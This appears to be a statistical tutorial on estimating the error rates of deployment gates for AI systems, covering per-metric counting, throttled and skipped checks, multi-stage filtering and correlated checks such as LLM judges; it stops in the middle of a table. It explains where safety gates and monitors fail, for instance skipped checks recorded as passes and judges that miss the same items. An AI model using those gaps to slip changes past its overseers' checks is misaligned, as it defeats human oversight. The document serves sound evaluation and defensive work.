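# Estimating false-positive and false-negative rates of deployment gates with bootstrap confidence intervals

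## What is a deployment gate, and what are its two error rates?

A deployment gate is a rule that uses measurements of an AI system, or of a change to it, to decide whether to pass or block it. Software teams have long placed such checkpoints between writing code and releasing it. Teams that build on large language models now use them to decide whether a new model version, a refreshed dataset or an edited safety filter may reach users. Anything submitted to a gate is called an item. A gate can make two kinds of error, blocking a safe item or passing a risky one. A team can estimate how often each error occurs if it has enough items whose true status it knows.

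### From measurement to decision

The simplest gate has one metric, a number computed from the item, and one threshold. Suppose a company has retrained its customer-support chatbot. Before release, an automated job sends the new version a fixed set of provocative prompts, a scoring tool rates each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the job averages the ratings. The threshold is 0.05. The new version averages 0.07, so the gate blocks it, the old version stays in service, and the engineers look for the replies that raised the average.

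*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) sets this limit for a multilingual support chatbot and names Perspective API as the scoring tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes that tool as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A team that switches to another scorer and keeps the limit at 0.05 has, statistically, a new gate, and what the team knew about the old gate's errors may not apply to it.

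Gates used in practice usually combine several metrics. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) presents a five-metric gate built for a marketing assistant. Its requirements include a task success rate of at least 80%, a safety test pass rate of at least 95%, and a 95th-percentile response time under 15 seconds. A build that meets all five thresholds gets PROMOTE, and one that falls below 70% of any target (for example, a safety pass rate under 66.5%) gets ROLLBACK. Any other build gets HOLD, and engineers review it manually.

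Intermediate decisions of this kind are common. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) has four outcomes for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". The last exists so that missing evidence never counts as a pass. Catapang's gates return pass, block or throttle. Throttling lets a system run at reduced capacity, for instance when its projected emissions per query exceed a regional budget.

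### Two ways to be wrong

To tell whether a gate's decision is wrong, we compare it with a reference label, a judgement of "safe" or "risky" that someone makes independently of the gate. In Catapang's protocol, two reviewers supply this label without knowing what the gate decided. Tabulating the decisions against the labels gives a table with four cells.

| | Reference label: safe | Reference label: risky |
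|---|---|---|
| **Gate passes the item** | correct pass | false negative |
| **Gate blocks the item** | false positive | correct block |

"Positive" has the sense it has in medicine, where a positive test is one that raises the alarm. The two error rates are then

FP rate = Pr(block | safe)

FN rate = Pr(pass | risky)

where the vertical bar reads "given that the item is". Each rate lives inside one column of the table. If 100 safe items come before the gate and it blocks 5, the FP rate is 5%. If 20 risky items come before it and it passes 2, the FN rate is 10%. The 100 safe items have no bearing on the FN rate at all, and a team with thousands of safe items and a handful of risky ones knows a good deal about the first error and very little about the second.

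These formulas are Catapang's, and they never count a throttled item as an error, because throttling is neither passing nor blocking. A gate that throttled every item would therefore have FP and FN rates of zero. Anyone who reports the two rates for a gate with a third decision should also report how often the gate makes that decision, separately for safe and risky items, or else state beforehand whether a throttle counts as a pass or a block.

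Even a gate with only two decisions can't be judged by one error rate alone. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which studies checks on whether an AI agent has finished its task, points out that a gate that rejects everything never accepts defective work but is worthless. The paper considers a gate that accepts everything worse, even though it never rejects good work, because it also issues receipts saying that the work is done.

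Both cases occur in practice. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) examined 13 automated checks on an agent that builds interactive artefacts on request, to see which were fit to become gates. One check fired on 174 of 175 broken builds, but also on all 175 acceptable ones. As a gate, it would have an FN rate below 1% and an FP rate of 100%. Another check never fired on any of the 350 builds, so it would have an FP rate of zero and an FN rate of 100%.

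Suppose a gate blocks 30% of all items at random. It blocks 30% of safe items and passes 70% of risky ones, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The sum is the same whatever share it blocks. A gate with two decisions therefore does better than random blocking only if its error rates add up to less than 100%. Xu measures how far the sum falls below 100%. For the best of the 13 checks, which fired on 63 of 235 broken builds and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, the difference is 22 percentage points.

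Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. If the toxicity limit drops from 0.05 to 0.03, the gate still blocks everything it blocked before, plus some more, so the FN rate cannot rise and the FP rate cannot fall. The right threshold depends on how bad a delayed release is compared with a harmful one, which data about the gate cannot determine.

### Other names for the same errors

The distinction is older than AI. In acceptance sampling, a factory inspects part of a lot to decide whether to accept or reject all of it. Course notes from the University of Rhode Island define the producer's risk as the probability of rejecting a good lot and the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting a bad one. Each risk is named after the party that bears the loss. The producer's risk is the FP rate, and the consumer's risk is the FN rate.

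Recent papers use other names for these errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues call them false accepts and false rejects. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), on how many tests a model should have to pass before release, uses "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate" for a single test and "false clearance" for the whole gate.

The terms "positive" and "sensitivity" are easy to misread because their meanings vary between sources. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys the programs that mark a model's answers right or wrong during training, and it uses "positive" to mean that the checker accepts the answer. Its false positive is a wrong answer accepted, which in a gate is a false negative. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test detects, so for a gate it would be the share of risky items blocked. Pollanen instead uses it for the share of *good* candidates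 that the gate keeps.

| Source | Term | Equivalent for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| University of Rhode Island | producer's risk; consumer's risk | FP rate; FN rate |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | false-reject rate; false-accept rate | FP rate; FN rate |
| Pollanen | false-alarm rate; miss rate | FP rate; FN rate, of one test |
| Pollanen | sensitivity; false clearance | 1 − FP rate; FN rate, of the whole gate |
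| Xu | false-positive rate; true-positive rate | FP rate; 1 − FN rate, of one check |
| Gupta and Joshi | false negative; false positive | FP; FN (labels reversed) |
| Zeloni and colleagues | unsafe promotion, under a simulated regression | FN rate |

The table omits the "false-ship rate" because it is not an FN rate, despite its name. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) defines it as the probability that a change does no good, given that the gate shipped it, whereas an FN rate is conditioned on the change doing no good.

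### Given the truth, or given the decision

When an item passes the gate, a release manager wants to know how likely it is to be risky, which is Pr(risky | pass). The FN rate is instead Pr(pass | risky), the number of risky items that passed divided by all risky items. Pr(risky | pass) has the same numerator but divides it by all items that passed, including safe ones, so it depends on how common risky items were in the first place.

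Suppose 1,000 items, 200 of them risky, go through a gate with an FP rate of 5% and an FN rate of 10%. The gate passes 20 of the risky items and 760 of the 800 safe ones, so 2.6% of the 780 items that pass are risky. That percentage would change with the mix of risky and safe items, even if the gate's error rates stayed the same.

| Risky items in 1,000 | Risky among those passed | Safe among those blocked |
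|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 of 525 (9.5%) | 25 of 475 (5.3%) |
| 200 | 20 of 780 (2.6%) | 40 of 220 (18.2%) |
| 20 | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 49 of 67 (73.1%) |

In general, if π is the share of items that are risky and the gate only passes or blocks,

Pr(risky | pass) = π × FN rate / [π × FN rate + (1 − π) × (1 − FP rate)]

In the bottom row, where few items are risky, nearly three in four blocks are mistakes, even though the gate blocks only one safe item in twenty. Engineers who use such a gate will conclude that it is faulty. Xu's best check has the same problem. In Xu's sample, where 43% of builds were broken by construction, 63 of the check's 78 alarms were right. But Xu calculates that if only 10% of builds were broken, 4.3% of all builds would trigger false alarms and 2.7% would trigger true ones.

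The mix of good and flawed candidates can also cause problems in the opposite direction. Pollanen considers a training sweep that yields 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones. For 99% of cleared candidates to be good, the gate must clear flawed ones at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears good ones, so an FN rate of 10% would be far too high.

A gate's false-ship rate, the share of shipped changes that fail to help, can differ widely from its FN rate. In Schultzberg's worked example, the gate uses the result of an offline test to ship a change, kill it, or send it to an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. It ships 14% of changes and keeps the false-ship rate at or below 10%, so of 1,000 changes, 140 ship and at most 14 of those fail to help. Under the example's assumptions, roughly 430 of the 1,000 changes fail to help. If all 430 count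 as risky, the FN rate is at most 14 in 430, or about 3%. A reader who mistook the 10% for an FN rate would think the gate three times worse than it is.

A team may hope to measure FP and FN rates on a sample rich in risky items and apply them where risky items are rare, which it cannot do with Pr(risky | pass). For medical tests, *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* traces the stability of such rates to the assumption that only the patient's true status affects the result. Gates will often violate the equivalent assumption. Once engineers have fixed the blatant failures, the remaining risky items are likely to be subtle, and the FN rate goes up even though the rule hasn't changed.

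### A protocol for estimating both rates

Catapang's paper is mainly a design for gates, but its appendix sets out a preregistered protocol for testing whether they work. Preregistered means that Catapang fixes the quantities of interest, the sampling and the analysis before anyone collects data. The primary endpoints are the FP rate and the FN rate for each stage and each metric.

The pipeline has four stages: data, training and alignment, deployment, and monitoring. Each stage has three gates. The metric gate compares measurements, such as mean toxicity during alignment or the hallucination rate at deployment, with thresholds. The governance gate checks documentation, lawful processing of data and human oversight. The eco gate checks carbon emissions against a budget, and water use where a water budget applies. A single breached threshold or failed governance check blocks the system.

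Catapang sets a target of 150 pre-release items, spread across data refreshes, alignment runs, guardrail edits and configuration changes, plus 40 runtime incidents of varying severity. Teams must register their exact thresholds before the analysis so that they can't adjust them after seeing the outcomes to get a flattering error rate. The paper deliberately presents the design without testing it, and Catapang says that claims about the gates' error rates remain untested until someone carries out the protocol.

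Each estimated rate should come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. This doesn't guarantee that any particular interval contains the true rate. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how surely an interval contains the true value.

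Catapang computes the confidence intervals with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the original items with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the error rate and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 results estimates how much the error rate would vary across new studies. The protocol also fixes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that a second analyst with the same data and software can repeat the same draws.

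Catapang bases the sample sizes on a comparison with null rates, which are the error rates a statistical test assumes unless the data provide strong evidence against them. The examples given are 5% for false positives and 10% for false negatives. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019) lists the same figures as the most common targets for producer's and consumer's risk, though Catapang doesn't make this connection. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null rate when the true rate is a specified different value. Catapang puts it at 80% for the planned samples, assuming "moderate effect sizes".

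## How are the rates counted for each stage and each metric?

A team estimates a gate's error rates by making a table with one row per item and counting rows. The hard part is deciding what gets a row and which rows belong in the denominator, because a different choice can change a rate several-fold.

### From log entries to rates

Each row represents one item the gate decides on. If the chatbot company tests a new version on 500 prompts, the gate makes one decision, so the version is the item and the prompts are part of the measurement. Giving each prompt its own row would produce 500 rows from a single gate decision. The reference label also belongs to the version. Pollanen also treats each candidate as acceptable or not, and includes the noise from a benchmark's limited set of questions in the tests' error rates.

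If engineers repair a blocked version and resubmit it, the gate makes a second decision and the table gets a second row. That row should record which earlier item it came from, because the two rows are not independent. Xu lists this dependence as a limitation of the 13-check study, where one request could produce several builds.

Each row then needs a stage, namely the one whose gate made the decision. For each metric it needs the measured value, the threshold, and whether the value breached it. The reference label comes last. Because Catapang's reviewers work blind to the gate's decisions, their labels stay in a separate file until someone joins the two by item identifier. Four finished rows from one stage might look like this:

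| Item | Toxicity limit | Privacy limit | Decision | Reference label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-07 | no breach | no breach | pass | safe | correct pass |
| A-12 | breach | no breach | block | safe | false positive |
| A-23 | no breach | breach | block | risky | correct block |
| A-31 | no breach | no breach | pass | risky | false negative |

The analyst then counts blocks among the safe rows and passes among the risky ones.

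The worked examples from here on use an invented data set of 150 pre-release items, the same number as Catapang's target. It has 50 data refreshes at the data stage, 50 alignment runs at the training and alignment stage, and 50 guardrail edits and configuration changes at the deployment stage. At each stage, 35 items are safe and 15 are risky.

| Stage | Safe items blocked | FP rate | Risky items passed | FN rate |
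|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 35 | 11.4% | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Training and alignment | 3 of 35 | 8.6% | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Deployment | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0 of 15 | 0.0% |
| All three | 8 of 105 | 7.6% | 5 of 45 | 11.1% |

The study has 150 items, but each stage's FN rate is based on only 15. One more missed item at the data stage would raise the rate from 20.0% to 26.7%. No stage can have an FN rate of exactly 10%, the null rate in Catapang's example, because one miss gives 6.7% and two give 13.3%. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genetic sequences, has the same problem, though its possible rates are closer together. Its test set has 362 negatives, so an FP rate of exactly 1% is impossible, and the paper reports the nearest possible value, 4 in 362, or 1.105%.

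The data set leaves out the monitoring stage, whose gate checks systems already in use. Catapang's runtime incidents can supply the risky items for an FN rate at that stage, since most incidents are things that went wrong. Estimating an FP rate would also require data from uneventful periods in which the gate could have raised a false alarm.

### What a rate "per metric" can mean

Catapang asks for rates per metric, but the gate's decision depends on all the metrics together. A single breach is enough to block an item, so a metric blocks an item if the item breaches that metric's threshold. An item that clears the toxicity limit, however, may fail on another metric and never reach a user. A metric's FN rate therefore counts the risky items that would have passed if that metric had been the only one.

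It also matters what "risky" means. Suppose a retrained chatbot gives out customers' home addresses in perfectly polite replies. The reviewers call it risky. The toxicity check finds nothing, and it is right, since there is nothing toxic to find. Whether this item counts as a miss for the toxicity check depends on which of two formulas the team uses:

Any-risk FN rate of a metric = Pr(no breach of the metric | risky in any way)

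Own-risk FN rate of a metric = Pr(no breach of the metric | risky in the way the metric should catch)

Of the 15 risky items at the training and alignment stage, 6 produce toxic replies and 9 leak personal data. The toxicity check flags 5 of the 6 toxic items, 2 of the 35 safe items, and 1 of the 9 leaking items, in which the reviewers found no toxicity. A privacy check flags 8 of the 9 leaking items, including the one the toxicity check flagged, and a safe item that the toxicity check did not flag. With both checks, the stage blocks 3 safe items and passes 2 risky ones.

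| Rate for the toxicity check | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FN rate, any risk | 9 of 15 | 60.0% |
| FN rate, own risk | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| FP rate among items safe in every way | 2 of 35 | 5.7% |
| FP rate among all items without toxicity | 3 of 44 | 6.8% |

The last two rows differ because one counts the 9 leaking items, which are "safe" as far as toxicity goes, and the other leaves them out. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) scored Meta's safety classifier separately for each category of harm. Their "1-vs-all" method counts items with other harms as negatives, while "1-vs-benign" drops those items and keeps only the harmless ones. They warn that dropping them can remove hard negatives and make results look too good, as it does slightly here.

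An own-risk rate can vary widely from one kind of risk to another. *YouthSafe* (2025), a benchmark of risks to young users, found that the moderation model WildGuard missed no cases of identity abuse and impersonation, while Llama Guard 3 missed all of them. In another category, every existing tool in the comparison missed at least 57% of cases. A single FN rate averaged over categories would mostly reflect how many items of each kind were in the test set.

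Which rate to use depends on what the team wants to decide. To find checks fit to become gates, Xu scored them against an overall label, "broken" or "acceptable". A check that detected its own kind of fault perfectly could still fail that screen if the fault had little to do with whether a build worked. The any-risk rate is close to useless for deciding whether to repair a check, because it counts leaked addresses against the toxicity check, and missing those is no reason to rebuild it. Own-risk rates require reviewers to record the kind of risk as well as its presence. Catapang's reviewers write a rationale for each label, and a team could use these to code the kind of risk, preferably before anyone sees the gate's decisions.

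Neither per-metric rate is the gate's rate, which depends on how the checks' errors overlap.

### Throttled items, missing values and checks that never ran

The invented gates only pass or block. If a gate has a third decision, how a team counts it can affect the rates more than the quality of the gate does. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter for malicious text that reaches AI agents through external tools. The filter allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. In one configuration, it had an FP rate of 11.70% and caught 94.77% of malicious requests if referrals counted as blocks. If they didn't, the figures were 1.51% and 0.80%. Neither pair of rates shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all requests to a person.

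Medical researchers have the same trouble with inconclusive test results. One remedy, which Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, describe, is a table with six cells instead of four. Suppose the deployment gate had throttled 3 of the safe items it passed and 2 of the risky items it blocked:

| Deployment gate | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
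| Pass | 31 | 0 |
| Throttle | 3 | 2 |
| Block | 1 | 13 |

Catapang's formulas still give an FP rate of 1 in 35 and an FN rate of 0 in 15. If the analyst drops the throttled items, the denominators shrink to 32 and 13. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every unclear result as an error. The FP rate is then 4 in 35 (11.4%) and the FN rate 2 in 15 (13.3%). *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers in its main analysis and excluded them in a secondary one.

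Stahlmann and colleagues caution that the harsh rule is itself likely to give biased estimates, so it is better used as a bound than as the headline figure. The bound is reasonable for a gate because a risky system running at reduced capacity still reaches some users. A team can report these worst-case rates beside those from its registered convention.

Missing values need to be counted separately from throttles, because a throttle normally follows from a valid measurement and a missing value means there was none. Stahlmann and colleagues also distinguish uninterpretable results, where the test ran but produced nothing usable, as when a toxicity scorer returns an error. They relay the advice to keep valid intermediate results in the six-cell table and to put missing and uninterpretable ones in a separate table, also split by true status.

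Catapang prescribes complete-case analysis for each metric. If an item has no toxicity score, the analyst leaves it out of the toxicity rates but keeps it for every metric that has a value, and reports how many items were left out of each metric. This is harmless when values go missing for reasons unrelated to risk, but a scorer may well time out on the longest and strangest replies. If it timed out on 2 of the 6 toxic items, including the one the check would have missed, the own-risk FN rate would fall from 1 in 6 to 0 in 4. The gate still made a decision on those 2 items, so they stay in the denominator of the gate's own rates.

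When a check doesn't run, the gate may pass or block the change, depending on software settings. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if the job is a required check, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. But if a filter skips the whole workflow that contains the job, the check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*.

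Xu, who found skipped checks recorded as passes in a deployed suite, recommends a record with three values: the check fired, it ran without firing, or it did not run. From such a record a team can calculate two FN rates. If a skip counts as a pass and *s* is the share of risky items on which the check didn't run, then

FN rate in operation = *s* + (1 − *s*) × FN rate when run

Suppose a check skips 3 of 15 risky items and misses 1 of the 12 it runs on. Its false-negative rate is 1/12 (8.3%) when it runs, but 4/15 (26.7%) in operation, where skipped risky items also count as false negatives. Three of those four false negatives are skips, so a better threshold could prevent at most one.

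Blocking an item whenever a check fails to finish avoids those misses, but the check should not be credited with a detection. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), which tests security scanners for skills, the add-on packages that AI agents use, withholds any package whose analysis is incomplete and never counts this as a detection. A deployment gate can use the same method, with the block counted in the gate's error rates and the check recorded as "did not run".

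### Items that earlier gates have filtered

In the invented data set, each stage has its own 50 items. Many teams instead send each model version through all the gates in turn, so a later gate receives only the versions that the earlier gates passed.

The scanners in *RuntimeTickets* have two stages. The first analyses every package without a language model, and the second uses one to analyse only the packages that the first admits. The test set has 60 risky packages and 60 safe ones. In Cisco's scanner, the first stage alone admitted 40 of the 60 risky packages (66.7%), and both stages together admitted 11 (18.3%). If every analysis was complete, the second stage received 40 risky packages and passed 11, so its own false-negative (FN) rate was 27.5%, compared with 18.3% for the whole scanner. The gap is wider for safe packages. The second stage withheld 1 of the 49 it received (about 2%),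 while the whole scanner withheld 12 of 60 (20%). Reports should state which denominator they use, because readers could take either 27.5% or 18.3% to be "the FN rate at stage two".

A second problem remains even with a correct denominator. The first stage failed to recognise those 40 packages, and they may be harder for the second stage too. *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies* warns that ignoring such dependence between successive medical tests may lead to incorrect results. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a related pattern in which a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. For gates, the equivalent is a higher FN rate and a lower FP rate once earlier stages have removed most of the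 risky items.

The source of the risky items therefore matters as much as their number. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the chance of a wrong acceptance as varying from one wrong answer to the next. It concludes that a checker must be measured on errors from the system it will check, not on synthetic or borrowed ones. For a deployment gate, the relevant risky items are those that got past the data and alignment gates. A team that fills its sample with crude faults, which the data gate would have stopped, will probably get an FN rate that is too low.

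Teams can also run every gate on every item, including items an earlier gate blocked, and record what each gate would have decided. The rates are then comparable across stages because they all cover the same items. However, the later gates' rates will include items those gates would never receive in service, so teams should also report the filtered rates.

### Thresholds set in advance, and bands around them

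Suppose one of the two risky items that passed the training and alignment gate had a mean toxicity of 0.048, just under the limit of 0.05. After seeing this, an engineer could lower the limit to 0.047 and report an FN rate of 1 in 15 instead of 2 in 15. But the engineer chose the new limit to catch that item, so testing it on the same 15 items doesn't show whether it will catch the next risky one.

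Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much this overstates a test's accuracy. They pooled data on 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people each. For each study they chose as the cut-off the questionnaire score that best separated people with depression from the rest. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, although all the samples came from one population whose best cut-off was 8. On average the studies overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points, and studies of 1,000 people still overstated it by 1.8 points. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 beforehand, the average error was below one point at every sample size. A simulated study of 100 people had around 10 cases of depression, close to the 15 risky items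 at each invented stage.

Catapang's rule that teams register thresholds in advance guards against this bias. The protocol also has them log the threshold alongside each decision, since it can otherwise be unclear which threshold was applied. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had not logged the thresholds for each request, and they found four candidates for one threshold in their released code: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. Their filter also used different thresholds during a warm-up period. It blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run and only referred identical copies later. They could not establish from the records which blocking threshold applied after the warm-up.

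A fixed threshold still leaves open how much the results depend on that particular number. Catapang's protocol has the analyst vary each threshold within a band that the team also sets beforehand, and recompute both rates. With invented counts for the training and alignment gate, a band for the toxicity limit might give:

| Toxicity limit | Safe items blocked | FP rate | Risky items passed | FN rate |
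|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5 of 35 | 14.3% | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| 0.05 (registered) | 3 of 35 | 8.6% | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| 0.06 | 2 of 35 | 5.7% | 4 of 15 | 26.7% |

Here the FN rate doubles if the limit rises by 0.01, because two toxic items scored between 0.05 and 0.06. A small drift in the scoring tool could have the same effect, and the registered row alone would not show this. Levis and colleagues likewise advise reporting accuracy at every cut-off, not only at the best one. If the team comes to prefer 0.04 after seeing the table, it would need new items to estimate that limit's error rates.

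For the environmental checks, Catapang varies the assumptions behind the measurement, such as how much carbon the local electricity grid emits or how much water the cooling uses. A deployment with the same carbon budget can pass under one assumption about the grid and fail under another.

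## How do the errors of single checks add up to the error of the whole gate?

Catapang's gates block an item that breaches any one of their limits. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a similar rule for software rollouts, where a regression in one service indicator is enough to halt a release. Adding a check to such a gate can only block more items, so the FP rate can't fall and the FN rate can't rise. How much each rate changes depends on whether the checks err on the same items.

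### What independence would give

Suppose a gate has *k* checks, each of which flags 5% of safe items. A safe item passes only if it clears all of them. If the checks err independently, so that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from another neither more nor less likely, the item passes with probability 0.95^k. In general,

FP rate of the gate = 1 − (1 − α)^k

FN rate of the gate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

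where α is the FP rate of each check and m₁ to mₖ are the shares of risky items that the checks miss. With a miss rate of 30% for every check, the formulas give:

| Checks | FP rate of the gate | FN rate of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.81% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 0.0066% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.0006% |

Four mediocre checks seem to make an excellent gate, but one that blocks nearly one in five safe items. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the 34% figure for eight tests and adds that every extra guardrail metric in an A/B test makes a team more likely to block a good change. He calls this a "false negative", but it is a false positive in this report.

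If the checks aren't independent, their individual error rates only set limits on the gate's error rates. The gate's FP rate can't be lower than the highest single FP rate or higher than the sum of the single FP rates, and its FN rate can't be higher than the lowest single FN rate. With ten checks that each have a 5% FP rate, the gate's FP rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, use inequalities of this kind to limit the risk of Spotify's product decisions, however the metrics depend on each other.

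The upper limit also gives a simple way to budget for false alarms. If each of ten checks has an FP rate of at most 0.5%, the gate's FP rate can't exceed 5%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) presents this correction alongside a slightly looser one that assumes the checks are independent. The looser one would allow each check 0.512%, so a team loses very little by not assuming independence. The larger drawback is that lowering a check's FP rate usually requires loosening its threshold, which makes the check miss more risky items.

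The same arithmetic applies to gates in a row. The three stages of the invented data set have FP rates of 11.4%, 8.6% and 2.9%. If a safe release had to clear all three, and their errors were independent, 21.3% of safe releases would fail at least one. Without independence, that share could be anywhere from 11.4% to 22.9%. The pooled rate of 7.6% is below this range because it averages over items that each faced only one gate.

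### Checks that look for different faults

Multiplying the miss rates of single checks can give a badly wrong FN rate for the whole gate, even in a small, ordinary case. In the training and alignment stage of the invented data set, the toxicity check misses 9 of the 15 risky items (60.0%) and the privacy check misses 7 (46.7%). Multiplying these rates gives an FN rate of 28.0%, but the gate passes only 2 of the 15 items (13.3%), because most of the items that one check misses are items that the other was built to catch.

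Multiplying the own-risk miss rates instead, 1 in 6 for toxicity and 1 in 9 for privacy, gives 1.9%, about a seventh of the true figure. The privacy check doesn't test for toxicity, so its miss rate of 1 in 9 doesn't apply to toxic replies that get past the toxicity check.

Assuming that the checks err independently happens to work for safe items. The two checks flag 2 and 1 of the 35 safe items, which would give the gate an FP rate of 8.4% under independence. Its actual rate is 3 in 35, or 8.6%.

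### Checks that miss the same items

When several checks look for the same fault, they tend to miss the same items. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why this happens in medicine. Different tests may measure the same biomarker, and every test may do better on severe cases than on mild ones. Similarly, two toxicity scorers in a gate may have learned from similar data, and a subtle fault is hard for any scorer to detect. Something other than the item's quality can also affect several metrics at once. In Maiorano's 38 runs, success rates tended to fall as response times rose (a rank correlation of −0.47), which he links to time-outs and retries that harmed both.

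For two checks, a correction term makes the formulas exact:

FN rate of the gate = m₁m₂ + C(risky)

FP rate of the gate = α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂ − C(safe)

C(risky) is the share of risky items that both checks miss, minus the product m₁m₂. C(safe) is the share of safe items that both flag, minus α₁α₂. Each is a covariance, which is zero if the checks err independently and positive if they err together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, uses the same formulas in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Because the two covariances have opposite signs in the formulas, checks that err together block fewer safe items and pass more risky ones than independent checks would. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, report this pattern for medical tests under an "any positive"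 rule.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 560 actions that a gate for AI agents should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges. In fact 5.2% did, so C(risky) is about 4 percentage points and makes up most of the gate's FN rate. Pairing one of the judges with a set of text-matching rules worked much better. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. This may be because the rules and the judge work by different means, though Yang does not go as far as calling them independent. The corpora contained no attacker adapting to the gate.

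Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent them from making the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three providers on pairs of responses, one of them known to be better. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how one sentence bears on another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, or about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 25,000 expected if their errors were independent.

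### Pollanen's model of a gate with correlated tests

Pollanen builds a model in which the strength of this dependence is a single number. His gate runs *k* tests on each candidate and clears it if it passes at least *r* of them. With *r* = *k* the gate is "pass-all", which is the any-breach rule under another name. The other inputs are:

- *p*, the miss rate: the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test.
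- η, the false-alarm rate: the probability that an acceptable candidate fails a given test.
- Ω, the number of unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one.
- ρ, the correlation between the hidden scores that decide the tests, from 0 up to but not including 1.

Each candidate gets a random number θ from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It stands for whatever affects all the tests together. For a flawed candidate, a high θ means that the flaw is well hidden. On test *j* the candidate's hidden score is

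S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where ε is fresh noise from the same distribution, drawn separately for every test. The candidate passes if S is above a cut-off *c*. Pollanen sets *c* so that an unacceptable candidate passes with probability *p* and an acceptable one with probability 1 − η.

Once θ is fixed, the only randomness left is the separate noise, so the tests are independent again. The candidate passes each with probability

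u(θ) = Φ[(√ρ × θ − c) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability u(θ). Averaging over all values of θ gives the probability of clearing the gate:

Pr(clear) = ∫ Pr[Bin(k, u(θ)) ≥ r] φ(θ) dθ

Here Bin(k, u) is the number of passes and φ(θ) is the height of the bell curve at θ. The integral gives *q*, the gate's FN rate, when we use the cut-off for unacceptable candidates, and σ when we use the cut-off for acceptable ones, where σ is the share of them that the gate keeps, or 1 minus its FP rate.

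Correlation raises the FN rate so much because flawed candidates with a high θ are far more likely to pass every test. At ρ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.3, a flawed candidate with θ = 0 passes each test with probability 0.27 and all 20 with probability about 3 in a trillion. At θ = 2, those probabilities rise to 0.75 and about 1 in 300. Only one flawed candidate in 44 has a θ of 2 or more, but nearly all false clearances come from candidates with high θ. Averaged over θ, the FN rate is 0.094%, tens of millions of times the rate for independent tests.

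### What correlation costs

Pollanen's main calculations use a miss rate of 0.3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. The target is precision, the probability that a cleared candidate is acceptable, which depends on Ω as well as on the gate's error rates. These are the pass-all suites that reach it:

| ρ | Tests for 90% precision | Tests for 99% precision | Good candidates kept at 99% |
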